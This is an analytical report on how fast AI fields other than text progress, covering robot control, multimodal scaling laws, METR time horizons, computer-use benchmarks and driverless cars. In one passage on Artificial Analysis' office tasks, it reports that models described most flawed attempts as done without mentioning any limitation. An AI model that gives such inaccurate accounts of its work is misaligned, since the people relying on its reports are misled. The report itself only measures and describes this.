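General-purpose language models can now control simulated robots, though not reliably. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis tested several models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. It is not a specialised robot controller, so the result is an example of progress in language models carrying over to robotics. However, the test did not involve the real friction and contact that make handling objects difficult, and a 39% failure rate is too high for practical use.

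Unfamiliar homes are a harder test than factories because every kitchen is different. In April 2025 the start-up Physical Intelligence showed its vision-language-action model π0.5 controlling a two-armed robot on wheels as it tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the model's training data. The model performed better as the number of homes in its training data grew, which fits Lin and colleagues' finding about variety. With about 100 homes, it did nearly as well as a model trained in the test home itself. In November 2025 a later model, π*0.6, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

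These results are real advances on RT-2, which could not fold a towel. But they come from the developer's own tests of a short list of chores, and two hours is too short to show how often a household robot would need help over a year.

### Brooks's scorecards

Brooks has kept the longest public record of robotics forecasts. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions with target dates to temper what he saw as hype, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. In his review at the start of 2023, while others were forecasting rapid progress, Brooks (2023) wrote that he had probably been too optimistic and now expected even slower progress.

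The table shows Brooks's main predictions about physical robots. The last column combines his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) with his mid-year review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026).

| Prediction from 2018 | Date | Brooks's assessment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | Not before 2030, but by 2040 | Very slow progress on hands with fingers; suction grippers much better |
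| A robot can get around almost any US home, including steps and clutter | Laboratory demonstration not before 2026; expensive product not before 2030; affordable product not before 2035 | No demonstration yet; product dates in danger of being too early |
| A robot gives elderly people physical help with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | Not before 2028 | Called correct early |
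| A robot carries a package from a vehicle into a house | Demonstration not before 2025; in use not before 2028 | No plausible demonstration; second date called correct early |
| A robot seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | Not before 2048 | Open |

Brooks called two predictions correct about 18 months before they were due because there had been no visible progress in eight years. Making the call early is reasonable for predictions about products in use, since a robot that nobody has demonstrated is very unlikely to be on sale by the end of 2027.

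Brooks's record is weaker as evidence of forecasting skill. "Not before 2028" counts as correct whether the robot arrives in 2028 or 2100, so anyone who expects slow progress can score well by choosing cautious dates. Brooks also grades himself, and his company Robust.AI sells wheeled warehouse robots rather than humanoids. He does give some predictions a latest date as well, and he openly marks those that turn out too optimistic. The forecast of dexterous hands by 2040 is a better test of skill because it could prove too optimistic or too pessimistic.

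In 2025 he added that usable dexterity would "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". "Pathetic" is open to interpretation, especially as he also thinks dexterity may improve markedly by then. He does not reject robots that learn, and points out that suction grippers can work with visual data alone because the soft cup adapts to whatever it touches. He expects specialised grippers to open up large markets before anyone copies the human hand.

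Some of Brooks's criticisms soon became outdated. In January 2026 he wrote that humanoid robots had not demonstrated any practical work, and by November one was packing car parts at Mercedes-Benz. Others still apply. He complained that companies' plans for home robots relied on a person controlling them remotely, and that the "homes" in humanoid videos had wide, clear walkways and nobody living in them. Physical Intelligence ran its tests in real homes, but its wheeled robot can't climb the steps that Brooks's prediction requires.

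Most of the optimists' forecasts are harder to grade because they have no date. One exception, quoted in the January scorecard, came from a humanoid company's chief executive, who expected humanoids in 10% of US households by 2030. That would mean about 13 million robots within four years, starting from almost none. By comparison, the company that Brooks co-founded has sold about 55 million cleaning robots, which are far simpler and cheaper, over more than two decades. The deadline has not passed, but nothing in the record of 2026 makes 10% look achievable. Humanoid makers had also become more cautious, and in December 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that many of their leaders considered the robots overhyped.

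### How the 2023 forecasts turned out

Eyal and a co-author correctly predicted that robotics would advance in 2023, a modest forecast that RT-2 alone confirms. The start-up roboticist who wrote in October 2023 was more specific, expecting household and factory robots to start being useful for some tasks by 2026 while remaining expensive, rare and not very reliable. This describes the factory robots of late 2026 well, but whether it describes household robots is debatable, because the evidence is mainly developers' demonstrations. Researchers surveyed in 2016 had expected robots to fold laundry by 2021, but this did not look feasible until 2025, though not yet at a shop employee's speed.

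Zeta Alpha doubted that there would be a massive breakthrough before reinforcement learning became extremely sample-efficient in simulation. No robot since then has done for physical work what ChatGPT did for text, so by that standard the forecast has held up. But the reasoning was only partly right, because robots improved a great deal without that advance, mostly through human demonstrations and web data. Zeta Alpha's other prediction in the same article, that plugging in ready-made models would help robots in 2023, was more accurate.

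Poor sample efficiency is still a serious obstacle. With web data in its training, PaLM-E needed only 320 examples of each planning task, but planning is the part of the job that most resembles text. For physical skills, robots still need many demonstrations in many places, and the last few percentage points of reliability are the hardest to gain. Developers have returned to reinforcement learning for these final gains. Physical Intelligence used it to train π*0.6 on the robot's own attempts and on corrections from people, which roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks. This training took place on real robots, after the model had learned the basic skill by imitation.

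## Training one model on text, images and sound

Heikkilä and Heaven's forecast that chatbots would become multimodal came true sooner than any other from the turn of 2023. About three months after they published it, on 14 March 2023, OpenAI presented GPT-4 as a model that could interpret pictures as well as text, although ChatGPT's users could not send it pictures until September. Google announced Gemini on 6 December and said it had trained the model on several modalities from the start. On 13 May 2024, OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a single network for text, pictures and sound.

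By 2026 leading models were normally trained on text, images and sound together, but their developers published few details of the training, as Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues complain in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026). Most of the public evidence on whether training on one modality improves or worsens performance on another therefore comes from much smaller research models.

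### Attached and native designs

Chatbots became multimodal quickly partly because developers could attach an encoder, a network that processes pictures or sound, to a finished language model. DeepMind had done this with Flamingo. A native multimodal model, by contrast, is trained on several modalities together from the start.

The design affects how much a multimodal model gains from progress in text. If a model has an encoder attached to a language model, a developer can swap in a better language model and keep most of the other components. A native model has no separate language component to replace, so the developer has to retrain the whole model. Progress in text then helps only through better methods, or if learning from text makes the model better at pictures.

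*NaViL* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that a model trained from scratch needed more than ten times as much captioned-picture data to reach a similar loss to one that started from a trained language model. Enlarging the language model from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters kept lowering the loss, whereas enlarging the image encoder soon stopped helping unless the language model grew too. This favours forecasts based on text, because the language model limited what the whole system could do.

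Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, found that native models, which are trained from scratch, could catch up with a model already trained on more than 2 trillion tokens of text. A native model matched it on captions after fewer than 100 billion multimodal tokens, but could need up to a trillion to match it on plain text and on documents that mix text with pictures. The two teams may have reached different conclusions because their data differed. Tian and colleagues trained only on noisy captions, which teach a model little about language, while Shukor and colleagues also trained their native models on ordinary text.

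Native training requires less training in total if the 2 trillion text tokens are included. A company that already owns a good language model has done that text training, which makes attaching an encoder more attractive.

Some native models pass pictures through their own image network before the main transformer, a design called late fusion. Early-fusion models feed squares of the picture almost directly into the transformer. When Shukor and colleagues trained both kinds from scratch, the two designs reached about the same loss for the same amount of computation, but early fusion used less memory and trained faster.

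### A scaling law for pairs of modalities

Training one network on both text and pictures could lead to cross-modal transfer, where learning from one helps the model with the other. It could also cause interference, where the model gets worse at one modality because learning another takes up capacity.

In January 2023, while forecasters were still publishing their lists, Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, tried to predict which effect would win. The team, mostly at Meta, ran more than 250 experiments with models of 8 million to 30 billion parameters. They used seven kinds of data, including computer code and the chemical structures of molecules written as strings of symbols, and first fitted the Chinchilla formula to each kind separately. The exponents they found give the following multiples:

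| Data | Exponent for model size | Growth in model size that halves its penalty | Exponent for data | Growth in data that halves its penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.37 | 6.5 times | 0.32 | 9 times |
| Molecules | 0.37 | 6.5 times | 0.26 | 14 times |
| Speech with transcripts | 0.32 | 9 times | 0.24 | 18 times |
| Speech | 0.31 | 9 times | 0.24 | 18 times |
| Text | 0.18 | 47 times | 0.22 | 23 times |
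| Images | 0.13 | 207 times | 0.13 | 207 times |
| Images with captions | 0.12 | 323 times | 0.11 | 545 times |

A forecaster who assumed that loss would fall at the same rate for images and speech as for text would have greatly overestimated progress on images and underestimated it on speech. However, Cuervo and Marxer later found that speech models' command of language improves much more slowly than that of text models, so a fast-falling loss on speech doesn't guarantee that a model will speak sensibly.

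Aghajanyan and colleagues then trained models on pairs of modalities, with half the tokens from each, and added three terms to the average of the two separate losses:

L(pair) = (L(first) + L(second))/2 − C + A/N^α + B/(D1 + D2)^β

C is the most that the two modalities can gain from information they share. The last two terms measure competition, which shrinks as the model (N) and the two datasets (D1 and D2) grow. The constants A, B, α and β have to be fitted separately for each pair of modalities. If C is larger than the sum of the competition terms, the mixed model does better than two separate models trained on the same number of tokens per modality.

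The formula implies that two modalities can interfere with each other in a small model and help each other in a large one. For speech and text, the predicted crossover requiring the least compute was at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. The team trained a model just past that point, with 30 billion parameters and 50 billion tokens, and training on both together did work better than training on each separately. The result supports a prediction made in advance, but the team tested only one of its seven pairs at that scale.

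A model sometimes stopped improving on one modality while it improved on the other. In one run with 2.7 billion parameters, the loss on speech stayed flat for about 15,000 training steps. Larger models did this less, as one would expect if the modalities were competing for limited capacity.

### How much more data pictures need

A native model has one size, but each modality may need a different amount of data at that size. Shukor and colleagues found almost no such difference in early-fusion models that read text and pictures but write only text. In 457 training runs across all their designs, the best amount of data grew as compute to the power of 0.48 for both text and captioned images.

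Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, found a clear difference in models that also had to produce pictures. The researchers, at Meta and New York University, trained models from scratch to predict the next text token and to generate pictures by diffusion. They tried many model sizes at each of several compute budgets and recorded which size did best. If C is compute, N the best model size and D the best amount of data, their results for models without experts were:

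| | Model size | Data | Data needed at a given model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | N ∝ C^0.47 | D ∝ C^0.53 | D ∝ N^(0.53/0.47) = N^1.13 |
| Vision | N ∝ C^0.37 | D ∝ C^0.63 | D ∝ N^(0.63/0.37) = N^1.70 |

Suppose a developer enlarges a model 1,000-fold, from a billion parameters to a trillion. The best amount of text grows by a factor of 1,000^1.13, or about 2,500, while the best amount of visual data grows by a factor of 1,000^1.70, or about 126,000, roughly 50 times as much. The developer must either give the model too little visual data or use far more computation on text than the model's size justifies.

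The direction of the difference is more reliable than its size, because the factor of 50 depends heavily on the exponents. If the exponent for visual data were 0.58 instead of 0.63, the factor would be about 6. The calculation also extends the trend a long way. Even if the trillion-parameter model trained only on text, in the best amount, it would need more than 2 million times the computation of the small one.

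Tong and colleagues narrowed the gap with a mixture-of-experts design. In such a model, many layers contain a large set of small networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Adding experts therefore increases capacity without adding much computation. Their main version had 256 experts per layer and used 16 at a time, so it used only 1.5 billion of its 13.5 billion parameters for each token.

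With experts, the exponent for text data rose from 0.53 to 0.59, while the exponent for visual data barely moved, from 0.63 to 0.64. For a 1,000-fold larger model, the gap between visual and text data needs therefore shrinks from a factor of 50 to about 10. It shrinks only because text needs more data, so experts don't relieve a shortage of pictures or video.

The router also divided the experts between modalities without instructions to. It assigned far more of them to text than to images, especially in the early layers. Experts that handled both were more common in later layers.

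### A formula for text, images and sound

Khandelwal and colleagues studied all three modalities together in 268 training runs. They trained mixture-of-experts models of six sizes, from 457 million to 8.3 billion parameters, on up to 150 billion tokens. They represented every modality as tokens and trained the models to predict the next one. WavTokenizer converted sound into 40 tokens a second.

For each modality, the team replaced the number of parameters and the amount of data in the Chinchilla formula with effective values:

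L = E + A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

N_eff = N × exp(c × (1 − h))

D_eff = U × φ(r) × exp(v1 × h1 + v2 × h2)

φ(r) = 1 + R × (1 − exp(−(r − 1)/R))

The terms work as follows:

- **Effective parameters.** N is the total number of parameters, and h is the modality's share of the training tokens. If c is negative, the modality loses capacity as other data takes up more of the mixture.
- **Repetition.** U is the number of different tokens, and r is the number of times the model sees them. The function φ converts repeated passes into an equivalent amount of new data. However often the data is repeated, it is never worth more than 1 + R passes over new data.
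- **Transfer.** h1 and h2 are the shares of the other two modalities, and v1 and v2 are their effects. A positive v makes each token of the modality in question worth more, and a negative v makes it worth less.

With a single modality and no repetition, the formula becomes Chinchilla's again. The fitted values give these results:

| | Text | Images | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent for best model size | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
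| Exponent for best amount of data | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Effective parameters at a 10% share of the data | 66% | 47% | 19% |
| Value of a second pass, compared with new data | – | 63% | 76% |
| Value of a third pass | – | 23% | 43% |
| Value of a fifth pass | – | 3% | 14% |
| Effect of text (v) | – | −0.58 | −0.10 |
| Effect of images (v) | −0.56 | – | −0.80 |
| Effect of sound (v) | +0.15 | +0.13 | – |

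Sound benefits most from larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer should make a model for sound about 4.2 times as large and train it on 2.4 times as much data, whereas both should grow about 3.2 times for text. Sound also loses the most capacity when it shares a model. SODA, a 2026 study of audio models without experts, found the reverse, that data should grow faster than model size. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that their use of experts and carefully filtered recordings might explain the difference, so it is not yet established that model size should grow faster than data for sound in general.

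The team recommends no more than two passes over the same images or sound. For all but the smallest models, five passes over 5 billion image tokens gave a worse result than one pass over 15 billion different tokens, even though the five passes totaled 25 billion. Earlier work had found that models could make about four passes over the same text with little loss. But mixture-of-experts models also tolerate repeated text less well than other models, so that design may partly explain the lower limit for images and sound.

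Two passes is only a rule of thumb. When the team used its own formula to plan a 120-billion-parameter model with plenty of text but little sound, the best plan made 5.3 passes over the sound data and left more than a third of the text unused. The plan weighted text, images and sound equally, so even a fifth pass over the scarce recordings, though weak, helped more than another trillion tokens of text.

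Interference varies with the pair of modalities. In a mixture of a trillion text tokens and 100 billion image tokens, the images reduce the value of the text tokens by about 5%. With an exponent of 0.34, this raises the part of the text loss due to limited data by less than 2%. In an equal mixture of images and sound, the sound tokens lose about a third of their value, and the corresponding part of the sound loss rises by 23%.

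The transfer values may be unreliable. Removing the transfer term from the formula did not increase the average error, although the worst error rose from 2.2% to 2.6%. Removing the repetition term raised the average error by 49%, and removing the capacity term raised it by 38%. In a mixture of two modalities, the capacity and transfer terms both depend on the same share of other data, which makes their effects hard to separate. When the researchers refitted the formula without some of the runs, the estimated harm that images do to sound barely changed, but the small estimated benefits from sound were less stable, and the researchers treat them as zero.

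### Why the estimates for images disagree

Khandelwal and colleagues found that image data and model size should grow equally, while Tong and colleagues found that visual data should grow much faster than model size. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026), Wu, Wu and colleagues at Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong instead found that the size of their models should grow faster than the data, for both text and data with pictures.

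| Study | Design | Exponent for text data | Exponent for data with pictures | What the picture loss measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shukor and colleagues | No experts | 0.48 | 0.48 | Text that accompanies pictures |
| Tong and colleagues | No experts | 0.53 | 0.63 | Pictures generated by diffusion |
| Tong and colleagues | Experts | 0.59 | 0.64 | Pictures generated by diffusion |
| Wu and colleagues | Experts | 0.35 | 0.31 to 0.38 | Text that accompanies pictures |
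| Khandelwal and colleagues | Experts | 0.50 | 0.50 | Image tokens and captions |

The last column is probably an important part of the explanation. Tong and colleagues measured how well a model removes noise from a picture, using detailed numerical features from an existing vision network. Khandelwal and colleagues cut pictures into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of about 131,000 and measured how well the model predicts those tokens and the caption words. A tokenizer that discards fine detail leaves less to learn, so the model may need less data.

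The two groups also used different training data. Tong and colleagues used video, web pictures and stock photographs, while Khandelwal and colleagues used a curated set of captioned images. In experiments by Shukor and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, a larger share of picture data moved the best balance towards more data. That is the same direction as Tong and colleagues' result, though the shifts were modest.

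The teams also counted parameters differently. Khandelwal and colleagues counted all of them, including embeddings and experts that a token doesn't use, while Tong and colleagues counted only the active ones in models with experts. From Khandelwal and colleagues' smallest model to their largest, total parameters grew 18-fold but active parameters only tenfold. Computation depends on the active parameters, so Khandelwal and colleagues' exponents don't exactly give the best use of computing power. Pearce and Song had already shown with text that the choice of which parameters to count can change such an exponent greatly.

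The estimated exponent also depends on the fitting method. In a later experiment, the team at Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong used two standard methods to estimate the exponent for model size on text from the same runs, and got 0.65 and 0.58. This difference of 0.07 is not much smaller than the 0.10 gap between vision and language that produces the factor of 50.

For images alone, Aghajanyan and colleagues found an exponent for model size of 0.13, whereas Khandelwal and colleagues found at least 0.50 three years later. These exponents depend on the tokenizer, the dataset and the training method as well as on the modality. No team has repeated another's experiment with only the tokenizer or the loss changed, so nobody knows how much each difference contributes.

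### Whether pictures make a model better at text

Tong and colleagues trained one model on 520 billion text tokens and others on the same amount of text plus about 520 billion tokens of other data. Adding video without captions did not make the model worse at predicting web text and may have made it slightly better. Adding captioned pictures made it slightly worse, and the effect was larger when the captions differed more from ordinary web text. The researchers attribute this to the captions' unusual language rather than to the pictures. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because they compared only three sets of captions. All the mixed models did relatively worse on a private collection of notes that differed from the training text.

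The benefit of text for images was clearer. When the team kept the amount of image data fixed and added text, image generation improved at every budget they tried. A model trained on 20 billion tokens of questions about images and 80 billion tokens of general text also answered such questions better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of the questions alone. Video and captioned images also worked as supplements to the questions.

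General video helped even with navigation. The researchers trained models to predict what a moving robot's camera would see next, and replacing half of the navigation data with ordinary video led to better plans. In another experiment, increasing the share of navigation recordings beyond 1% of the training data did little to improve the results.

Wu and colleagues estimated how much more computation it takes to train a text model when pictures are added. To reach the same loss on text as a model trained on text alone, a model needed 4.7% more total computation with one multimodal token added for every ten text tokens, and 16.9% more with three. These increases are smaller than the 10% and 30% increases in data, so the model must have needed less ordinary text. But multimodal data includes captions and whole documents, and a model can learn about language from those without using the pictures.

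Three months later, the same team tested the two explanations against each other in *More Than Seeing* (2026). Wu, Wu and colleagues trained pairs of models on identical text, but replaced every picture in one model's data with a blank placeholder. The paired models' losses on ordinary text were within about 0.1% of each other, and their average scores on 15 language benchmarks were similar. The saving in the earlier study therefore probably came from the extra words.

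Pictures still helped in two ways. They made the text next to them easier to predict, and this advantage grew from about 3% of the loss to 8% over the range of budgets tested. They also improved spatial reasoning in text-only problems. The largest model trained with pictures averaged 44.3% on these problems, compared with 39.9% for the matching model trained with blanks. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks in a given order, the model trained with pictures solved 27.6% of problems and the one trained with blanks solved 21.0%.

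This is the best evidence that models can learn something from pictures and use it in text, because nothing else differed between the two models. The effect is modest compared with that of scale. Among models trained without pictures, the spatial score rose from 15.1% for the smallest to 39.9% for the largest. The benefit of pictures also varied irregularly with model size and disappeared at one of the six sizes.

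Khandelwal and colleagues found interference between text and images, which seems to conflict with these results, but most of it came from generating images. When they fitted the effect of text on each task separately, it was +0.40 for understanding images and −0.72 for generating them. The models in both studies by Wu and colleagues did not generate images. Tong and colleagues' models did, and text improved their image generation, so text does not always harm it. Khandelwal's and Tong's teams generated images in different ways, one by diffusion and the other by predicting tokens, which may explain why their results differ.

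### What progress in text can predict

Progress in text is a reasonable basis for forecasting progress in models that take images as input and answer in text. Shukor and colleagues found that the loss of their native models scaled with compute to the power of −0.049, almost the same as the −0.048 reported for GPT-3 on text alone. In attached designs, a larger language model lowers the loss directly. Forecasters in 2022 had good reason to expect that better language models would lead to better answers about images, although fine visual detail remained a separate problem.

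Progress in text models does not translate at any general rate into progress in models that generate pictures or sound. A forecaster who used a scaling exponent from text could be far too optimistic or far too pessimistic, depending on the tokenizer and training method a developer later chose.

Developers can make better forecasts from small models of their own. When Khandelwal and colleagues fitted their formula to the two smallest of their six model sizes, its worst error for the largest size was 8.3%. Fitting it to the five smaller sizes reduced the worst error to 2.5%. The full formula also predicted eight of nine losses within 2.6% in three new runs, one of which used a model 50% larger than any used for fitting. The ninth prediction, which was off by 6.7%, was for the text loss of a finished language model that the team trained further on a mixture with little text. The largest of these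 models used fewer than 4 billion parameters per token, and the team did not test whether the formula holds for much larger models.

Villalobos and colleagues had hoped that transfer from pictures and video would help developers who ran out of text, but the experiments so far show little sign that visual data can replace text on a large scale. Real pictures improved ordinary text prediction no more than blank placeholders did, and even the video in Tong and colleagues' experiment improved it only slightly at most. However, none of these teams trained a model that had exhausted its supply of text, which is when even a small benefit from other data would matter most.

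## How far other fields trail text

Measuring how far one field is behind another requires a unit that applies equally to writing software, operating a computer and driving a car. Scaling exponents don't work for this because the losses measure different things. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, uses the time a person would need for the same task. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* is the broadest such comparison, and covered nine benchmarks in July 2025.

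### Time horizons

A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon measures task difficulty, so a model with a one-hour horizon may need only a few minutes for a task that takes a skilled person an hour.

METR assumes that success falls along a logistic curve as tasks get longer:

p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−β × log2(h/t)))

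Here p is the probability of success, t is the time a person needs for the task and h is the model's time horizon. The constant c is the chance of guessing correctly, which is 0.25 for a question with four options and zero for most open questions. The slope β determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's software tasks gave an average β of about 0.6. With that slope, a model with a one-hour horizon would complete 77% of 15-minute tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks.

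METR used published results for the comparison and ran no new experiments. Where a benchmark's publishers reported results by task or difficulty level, METR found the values of h and β that fitted them best. Many publishers give only one overall percentage, which is not enough to determine both values, so METR assumed that β was 0.6 and searched for the horizon h that would produce the published score.

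Suppose a benchmark has three tasks that take a person 2, 8 and 32 minutes. A score of 50% implies a horizon of 8 minutes. A score of 90% implies about two and a half hours, and 95% implies more than six, although no task is longer than 32 minutes. High scores on short tasks are therefore a poor way to estimate a horizon. When METR tried the shortcut on its own software tasks, for which it had full results, the horizons were usually within 25% of the original estimates and always within a factor of two.

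### What METR found in 2025

| Field | Benchmarks | Time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | METR's own tasks, LiveCodeBench, MATH, Mock AIME, GPQA | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Records of Tesla's driver-assistance system | Not comparable in difficulty | About 20 months |
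| Questions about videos | Video-MME, CG-Bench | Not meaningful | Not meaningful |

The computer-use benchmarks test whether a model can operate ordinary programs and websites. On OSWorld, models work from screenshots, and more than 75% of sampled failures involved inaccurate mouse clicks. But the models also did badly on WebArena, where they could read a web page's structure as text, so poor vision and clicking may not fully explain the failures. METR was particularly unsure about OSWorld because it had only overall scores and had to assume the slope.

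For Tesla, METR used drivers' reports of how far the car went before a person had to take over, and converted distance to time by assuming 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. If the car fails at a constant rate, on average once every k minutes, it has a 50% chance of lasting k × ln 2 minutes without a failure, so one takeover an hour would give a horizon of about 42 minutes. The reports could be biased, since people may switch the system on only where they expect it to work.

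A longer drive also differs in kind from a longer software project. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because the problems are independent. Much of a long drive is similar, since a mistake at one junction has little to do with how the car handles the next. Tesla's horizon therefore mainly measures reliability, and a car that needs a person to intervene on half of its hour-long trips is of little use without a driver.

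The time horizon did not work as a measure for questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but the figure would mean little because a person can skip through a long video to find the answer. METR also tested GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, which marks the parts of each video needed for the answer. Doubling the length of those parts lowered accuracy by about 0.9 percentage points, and the confidence interval included zero.

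### Converting a ratio into a delay

The size of a 50-fold gap in years depends on the doubling time, because growing 50-fold takes log2(50), or about 5.6, doublings. The table uses the rates from the comparison of fields and software doubling times from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision with more tasks.

| Doubling time | Time to grow 50-fold |
|---|---|
| 89 days (software since 2024) | 1.4 years |
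| 4 months | 1.9 years |
| 131 days (software since 2023) | 2.0 years |
| 7 months (software from 2019 to 2025) | 3.3 years |
| 20 months (Tesla) | 9.4 years |

METR estimated that computer use was about two years behind the software and reasoning group. If both keep doubling at the same rate, computer use will reach each level two years after software does, but its horizon will always be 50 times shorter. The delay stays fixed and the ratio never closes. For other rates, the gap after m months is:

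gap = starting gap × 2^(m/d1 − m/d2)

Suppose text doubles every four months and another field starts 50-fold behind. After three years, the gap will still be 50-fold if the other field also doubles every four months. It will fall to about 6-fold if that field doubles every three months, and grow to about 7,400-fold if it doubles every 20 months.

Small differences in growth rate therefore matter far more in the long run than the size of today's gap. Researchers can estimate growth rates more reliably than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's software results while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter.

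### METR's cautions

In January 2026, METR published a list of common misreadings of its time horizon measure, written by one of the main researchers behind it. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, had a software horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The researcher did not know whether the true value was three and a half hours or six and a half. METR's revision that month narrowed the interval, but people had completed only 5 of its 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, and the times for the rest were estimates.

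The researcher also warned against treating the horizon as the length of work that people can hand over to AI. Some tasks are worth automating only if a model succeeds at least 98% of the time. Measuring a horizon at a 99% success rate would require about 300 very different tasks of each length, far more than METR had.

Horizons also differ greatly between fields for the same model. The researcher put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, but did not describe the test. METR's original measurements put the model's software horizon at about two hours, or about 60 times as long.

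The same proportional increase in time horizon may represent different amounts of progress at different lengths. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were barely harder for the systems than tasks that take two minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. If the same is true of computer use, its horizon, which has grown rapidly from a few minutes, could grow more slowly after it passes half an hour.

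### Computer use catches up with the old benchmark

When researchers at the University of Hong Kong and elsewhere introduced *OSWorld* in 2024, people completed 72.4% of its 369 tasks and the best model completed 12.2%. The team repaired faulty tasks in July 2025, so later scores are not strictly comparable with earlier ones. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, shows that the best single model's score on the repaired version rose from 43.9% that month to 62.9% in October and 86.0% in August 2026.

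METR's formula gives a rough estimate of how fast the horizon grew. If every task had the same length and β were 0.6, the rise from 43.9% to 86.0% in a year would mean 3.4 doublings, or one every three and a half months. This is close to the rate for software, as METR had expected.

But the typical OSWorld task takes a person only about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced 108 longer tasks, with a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the model has to claim travel expenses by following a guide, matching receipts with bank records and reacting to an email that arrives while it is working. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the new tasks, compared with 83.5% on the repaired OSWorld. It met 54.8% of the new tasks' intermediate requirements, so it often did much of the work without finishing.

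The two scores are more consistent than they look. If every task is treated as having the median length, Opus 4.8's score on the old benchmark implies a horizon of about 18 minutes, after METR's correction for tasks that people failed, and its score on the new one implies about 20 minutes. Some of this agreement may be luck, because the new tasks did not follow METR's curve closely. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed only 20% to 24% of tasks shorter than 45 minutes, whereas the curve predicts nearly 40% for a half-hour task. No model in that comparison finished any task longer than 163 minutes.

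If 20 minutes is about right, computer use had not gained much on software by June 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a software horizon of about 12 hours in February, 36 times as long. Software horizons passed 20 minutes sometime between May 2024, when GPT-4o reached about 6 minutes, and February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about an hour. Computer use was therefore roughly 16 to 25 months behind, which is similar to METR's estimate of the delay.

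Scores have risen since June, but they are hard to convert into a horizon. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 65.7% for the company's previous model. This score gives partial credit and covers only tasks that work without internet access, so it can't be compared with Opus 4.8's 20.6% for fully completed tasks. In simulations, Astra took about 40 minutes per task, down from 75.

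By December the best models could do shorter office work almost perfectly. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 98% using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. Most of the points they lost came from two tasks that required following a drawn line, much like the path-following drawings that models failed at in 2024.

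Inaccurate clicking has become less of a bottleneck, at least for the leading models on these tasks. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Dong (2026) still found click errors in September when grading more than 2,800 intermediate steps. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro, compared with 83.4% on the repaired OSWorld. Models also remain poor at noticing their own mistakes. Of the 400 finished attempts that lost points in Artificial Analysis' test, the model reported 349 as done without mentioning any limitation.

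Models still cost more to run when they work through a screen than through text. When Artificial Analysis let the top models edit the same files with code, they scored two to three points higher at a third to half of the cost. Developers can avoid part of the lag by giving a model a text interface, except with programs that only work through a screen.

### Driverless cars without a time horizon

METR thought Waymo, Google's sister company, was probably far ahead of Tesla, but left it out of the comparison because Waymo does not publish the necessary data. Waymo has claimed thousands of miles between human interventions since 2017, but METR could not tell what counted as an intervention. Even 1,000 miles between interventions, at 30 miles an hour, would give a horizon of 23 hours at 50% reliability, longer than the 12 hours that Claude Opus 4.6 reached for software nine years later. Waymo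 still earned little from driverless rides for years after 2017, so a long horizon at 50% reliability was evidently not enough for a taxi service.

Waymo's more recent record is much stronger. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) that the company was giving more than half a million rides a week. At the end of 2023, Toews could cite only dozens of regular users. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. The company did the analysis itself, but chance is an unlikely explanation over that many miles.

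On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries and paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year. Its cars continued to operate on city streets.

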